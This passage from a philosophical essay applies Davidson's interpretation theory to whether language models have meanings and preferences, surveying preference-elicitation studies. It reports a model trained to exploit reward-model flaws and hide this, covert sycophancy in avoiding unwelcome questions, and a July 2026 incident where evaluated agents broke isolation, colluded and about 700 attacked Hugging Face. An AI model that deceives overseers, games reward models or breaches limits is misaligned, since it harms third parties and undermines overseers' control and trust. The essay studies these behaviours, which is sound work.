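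To rule this out, the interrogator would have to see how the machine's words relate to the things they are about, so Davidson would let her watch it interact with the world. Even then, a machine that produced "That's a dog" whenever a dog walked past might have been built to do so. He therefore adds that thought and meaning "require a history of a particular sort" (p. 85), which in the simplest cases includes dealings with the things being thought or talked about. We can usually take such a history for granted in people. With a machine, we would have to observe some of it, but Davidson doesn't think this requirement prevents machines from having thoughts.

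A model trained only on text has never encountered a dog, although many of the people who wrote the text had. Davidson says of a similar case that someone's knowledge of dogs may have played a part in the machine's history without giving the machine any such knowledge. But many current models can also process pictures, run programs and search the web, so they interact with some of the things they talk about. Davidson admits that it is unclear exactly what history each kind of thought needs. His requirement that thought have a history is also disputed. If Ludwig is right that Robin could want blackberries on the day she came into existence, a creature can have thoughts without any history.

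In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meanings only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have them. Suppose Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window. Whether she is talking about an animal or a cricket bat depends on which she has in mind. If she means the animal but the object in the window is a cricket bat, what she said is false, even though her listeners would naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. If a model with no intentions produced the same sentence, nothing would settle which kind of bat it was about. They extend the point to all words, since any set of sounds or marks could have had endless other meanings. They accept that people can still learn truths from what models produce.

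One reply is that a model's words get their meaning from ours. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend a version of this view, arguing that even new text from a model can inherit its meaning from text that people wrote, much as a photocopy does. But they also see a difficulty in explaining how a model can introduce a new name for a new thing. This would be easy to explain if the model had beliefs, desires and intentions of its own.

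For reading values, the claim that models lack intentions matters more than the claim about meaning. If a model has no attitudes, then "I prefer A" expresses no preference when the model produces it. But a model's sentences could be meaningless and the model could still be after something. The infants who preferred crackers to broccoli showed it without saying so, and we could look for similar evidence in what a model does. (Davidson would not allow this, because he thinks that only creatures that communicate have thoughts.)

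In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask separately whether models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. On the first question, they discuss Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The lists did not include the rules or mention a board. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. So a model can learn a good deal about what a text describes from the text alone, at least when the subject is as simple as a board game.

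Goldstein and Levinstein find quite strong evidence that language models represent the world, but inconclusive evidence about whether they have desires. They think the answer depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. Davidson sets a related requirement in "Representation and Interpretation" (1990, pp. 89–90), where he says that a chess computer doesn't really want to win, because to have one desire an agent must have many. Language models are much less narrow than a chess computer, and can produce sensible answers about chess, flights and days of the week. But researchers have yet to show that these models' apparent preferences fit together and affect what the models do.

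### Sharing words, concepts and ends

The interpreter checked each translation of the stranger's sentences against what the stranger did. With a language model, she gives the words their ordinary English meanings before it has done anything, because it learned them from text that people wrote. The principle of charity is also easy to apply, since most of what a model produces is sensible by her standards. But a model that wanted nothing could produce much the same sentences, because it would have learned from many texts in which people say what they want.

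Davidson argued that if we can understand someone, we already share common ground with them. This is less reassuring with a language model, because the interpreter did not come to understand its words by making sense of its behaviour. That she finds them easy to follow is therefore not much evidence that it shares her values.

It helps to ask separately whether a model shares our words, concepts and goals. For example, a model shares the word "honest" if it uses the word in the same sentences as we do. It shares the concept if it also sorts new cases as we would, such as by classifying a true statement as dishonest when it is meant to mislead. It shares the goal if it gives honest answers even when other answers would be more welcome.

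A model can share a word with us without sharing the concept, as when Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant something like "brief". An agent can also share a concept but not the goal that goes with it. For example, a swindler has to understand honesty very well to tell which of his statements would ruin the swindle, but he doesn't aim to be honest. A model's thoughtful essay in praise of honesty is therefore good evidence that it shares the word, some evidence that it shares the concept, and very little evidence that it shares the goal of being honest.

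### Asking models to choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. The models had to reply with "A" or "B". Davidson's interpreter starts from very similar evidence, namely which of two sentences an agent would rather were true, but the researchers took for granted what the sentences meant to the models.

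They used 500 outcomes, repeated the questions, and presented each pair in both orders. They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistency, and the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Here Φ converts the gap between the averages, divided by the inconsistency, into a probability. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

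The fit was better for larger models. The largest had circular preferences among under 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, compared with a quarter for an agent that chose at random. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

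Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. For each country, they fitted a curve of the form *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* to the model's utility for saving *N* lives there. If *a* is 1 for two countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for one of them, then saving one life there has the same utility as saving ten in the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The difficulty with the two buyers and the house doesn't arise here, because all the utilities belong to the same model.

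Forced choices don't avoid the difficulty of separating belief from desire. GPT-4o ranked lives in the United States below lives in Pakistan. If a model represented Americans in danger as likely to be rescued anyway, it might choose the Pakistani lives while valuing everyone equally. The choices don't show whether the ranking came from unequal values or from a belief about rescue, just as the basket of red berries didn't show whether the stranger liked sweet things or feared poison.

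### When the question changes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one country in each pair, it preferred some countries to others. On a five-point scale, which included "No preference", it chose that option for every pair.

This could mean that the ranking was an artefact of forcing the model to choose. Someone forced to choose between two identical tins of soup will pick one, and may always pick the one on the left. But the five-point scale could also have hidden a real preference. Developers train models to avoid favouring one nationality, so "No preference" may be a learned reply that has little to do with how the model would choose in other situations. Mazeika and colleagues similarly say that GPT-4o may deny having such a preference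 if asked directly.

We could tell a preference from a tie-breaker by testing whether the agent still makes the same choice when it has to give something up. A shopper who takes the left-hand tin out of habit will take the right-hand one if it is half the price. GPT-4o's ratio of ten lives to one suggests that it had more than a tie-breaker, at least when it had to choose. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings rather than calculating ratios, so their experiment doesn't show what would happen to that ratio if the model could decline to choose.

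Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It took the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They infer that always answering "A" is the model's way of expressing indifference when it has no other, so they treat such answers as a 50–50 split. This interpretation is charitable in Davidson's sense, since it makes an apparent inconsistency reasonable. It also has independent support, because utilities fitted this way predict the models' other choices better.

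The two groups also seem to disagree about how stable the answers are. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version barely changed when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after long passages about software. Khan and colleagues gave 180 questions from opinion surveys to five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large). Changing only the order of the answer options on the scale, or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words, often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human surveys.

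In another of their experiments, the five models rated pairs of cover letters that had the same content but expressed different cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results for three of the six pairs of values.

These findings are compatible, because Mazeika and colleagues varied how they asked the question but always made the model choose between two outcomes, while Khan and colleagues changed the kind of answer the model could give. A ranking can be stable under rewording and still depend on the format of the question. Such a ranking describes how the model answers forced choices, and we need other evidence to find out whether it explains anything else.

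### Whether the preferences show up elsewhere

A want should help explain more than the choices we inferred it from. Maurice's dislike of cowardice did so, but Herb's feeling about Fiat did not. Several studies from 2026 apply this kind of test to language models.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They fitted utilities to each model's choices between outcomes, such as saving people of different religions or adopting different policies. The utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

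Zhou and Ackerman then told the models they were in a competition to write an essay, a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation. If the entry won, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. Three other language models judged the entries without being told which version of the prompt each came from. To check that the judges could detect better work, Zhou and Ackerman also made comparisons unrelated to the models' rankings.

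| First version of the prompt | Second version | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Winning brings about an outcome the model ranked highly | Winning brings about an outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do well because the competition is important | No appeal | 76.8% |
| The model is "world-class" at the task | The model is "skilled" at it | 61.2% |
| Winning pays for something harmful | No mention of a sponsor | 40.5% |

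The figure of 51.2 per cent is indistinguishable from chance. None of the seven models did reliably better on any of the four tasks when the prize was something it had ranked highly. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices are not evidence that the outcomes it prefers motivate it.

This is a good reason to doubt that the rankings work as human desires usually do, but it doesn't quite show that the models have no preferences. A human translator who prefers cats to frogs may well translate just as carefully for a frog charity. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional, in which case even a strong desire would have given them no reason to work harder. On the other hand, harmful prizes did lead to worse work, so the models weren't simply ignoring what the prompt said about the prize. (Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models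 to avoid, so this effect may be a product of that training.)

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, looked for preferences more closely tied to what the models were doing. They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model chose between two tasks and then had to start the one it chose. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose one thing over another, and take no position on whether models feel anything.

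In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, like putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, like inventing metaphors. The models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, even after the researchers allowed for how much text each task required. The difference was greater in more capable models. This is surprising because developers often reward models for doing tedious work.

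In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, and almost all of them preferred the kind that Wang and colleagues call "leisure". Wang and colleagues made these questions by letting models write whatever they liked, which was mostly contemplative essays, and then having a language model write questions that would call for similar answers. The models also preferred well-written questions in general, so their preference for leisure questions may partly be for the style.

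The models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect is 310 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. At that size, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise equal ordinary one about 14 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids displeasing people by not answering them. A model can therefore praise honesty yet avoid questions that require it. The finding doesn't show why the models do this. They might be avoiding low ratings, for instance, or sparing the feelings of the person who asked. The models also preferred questions from people who sounded distressed, which fits the second explanation slightly better, but either motive would produce much the same choices.

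More capable models had fewer circular preferences between questions. The evidence was weaker for choices between occupational tasks, because several models tended to favour either the first option or the second. Excluding the models that did this most weakened the correlation between capability and circular preferences to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues think these models should be included, since choices that depend on the order of the options are incoherent whatever the cause. Mazeika and colleagues treated a similar pattern as indifference, so how coherent a model seems depends partly on how charitably we interpret its choices.

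Results from other groups are also mixed. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Wang and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that different models stated almost identical values but often behaved inconsistently with them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines 15 kinds of choice task, because no single kind can identify everything a model prefers, and checks whether the preferences inferred from these tasks are consistent with those inferred from strategic games.

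Researchers also disagree about what it takes to reveal a preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes recent studies as revealing preferences when they record what models choose in detailed scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that a choice in an imaginary scenario is still only a stated preference, because it has no consequences. In their own study, models had to do the work they chose, which is an improvement, but it's hard to know whether alphabetising 80 words is any burden to a model.

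So far, models' choices seem to be better evidence of what they will choose in similar situations than of anything that guides their behaviour in general. Their preference for some kinds of work over others is currently a better candidate for a value than their ranking of nationalities, because it shows in their later behaviour. Neither has yet explained as much about a model as wanting something sweet would explain about the stranger.

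### Looking inside a model

If an agent's behaviour fits too many explanations, as Alice's did at the poker table, a natural next step is to look inside the agent. Researchers can inspect every number inside a language model, but nobody can examine a brain that completely.

Davidson thought that access to a system's internals would not be enough to tell us what it thinks. Someone who built a molecule-by-molecule copy of a person could know everything about its physical make-up and still have no idea what it was thinking (1990, p. 90). He also argued that a program specifies what a machine does with its symbols but not what they stand for, so we have to work that out from how the machine is related to the world.

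Researchers get round this by supplying the connection themselves. To train the probe for Othello-GPT, they needed to know the true board position after each move. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and found that in larger models the probes predicted the model's choices nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to them. This suggests the activity contains information about how the model will choose. But they trained the probes on the same forced choices that Khan and colleagues criticise. If a ranking of countries exists only because the model had to choose, a probe could still learn to predict it.

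In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether investigators could find an objective deliberately hidden in a language model. Developers often train language models using a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Reward models have flaws, and a language model can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents describing such flaws, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to avoid admitting that it did so.

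The model went on to exploit flaws in reward models that it had only encountered in the documents, without being rewarded for doing so. This makes it reasonable to attribute an objective to the model, and not only a collection of habits. A learned habit of adding chocolate to recipes would not explain why it acted on the other flaws. The objective of pleasing reward models explains all of these behaviours, and it predicted new ones.

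Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the model had been trained. Three teams could study the model's training data and internal activity as well as its answers, and they combined this evidence and found the objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of evidence contributed, but the experiment does show that investigators can sometimes find out more than a model discloses.

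One of the methods used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, each active for certain kinds of text. To label a feature, people or other language models read the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. The label is obvious if the texts are all about flaws in reward models, but whoever writes it has to recognise the similarity. If a feature tracked something we have no concept for, the texts might seem unrelated, just as berries with an ultraviolet sheen would seem unrelated to an interpreter who couldn't see it. The hidden objective was an easy case in this respect because the model had learned it from documents in English.

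Even a correct label for a feature doesn't establish what a model is trying to do. A detective and a burglar both have concepts of locks and alarms. A feature for flaws in reward models could be active because the model is exploiting those flaws or because it is avoiding them. The auditors could tell which by also looking at what the model did, and researchers can sometimes go further by changing a feature's activity and observing how the model's behaviour changes.

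Looking inside a model therefore reduces how much an interpreter has to assume, but it doesn't remove the need for a common framework. The auditors had to share enough concepts with the model to recognise what its features represented, and they needed a view about what counts as pursuing an objective. They did not have to share the model's objective of pleasing a reward model.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

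The auditors in that experiment could eventually check their answer with the people who had hidden the objective, but usually nobody knows the answer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

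METR concluded from what the agents did and wrote that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by an interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked, and not by a wish to steal the answer keys. The break-in alone would be weak evidence for either motive. Similarly, if we knew only that a student had broken into the school office at night, we couldn't tell whether they wanted to copy the exam answers or find out how the examiners award marks. It would help to know which drawer they opened and what they had told their friends.

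The agents' written reasoning and messages are useful evidence of this kind. The agents wrote them while working, before any investigator asked for an explanation, so there is less reason to suspect that they made up a motive afterwards. But to treat this writing as evidence of motive, METR had to assume that the words had their ordinary meanings and were connected to what the agent did next. Both assumptions are reasonable here, particularly where the actions matched the words, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produces its behaviour.

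Even if METR is right about the scorer, several explanations remain possible. An agent might have wanted to understand the scorer to get a higher score, in which case stealing the answers would have served the same end. It might have been trying to complete its assigned task and treated the scorer as the best guide to what the task required. Some of the 700 agents may have joined only because others asked them to, with no particular interest in the scorer. These explanations predict different behaviour in other circumstances. For example, an agent that only wanted a high score should lose interest in the scorer once it has the answers, and one that was following others should not investigate the scorer when it is alone.
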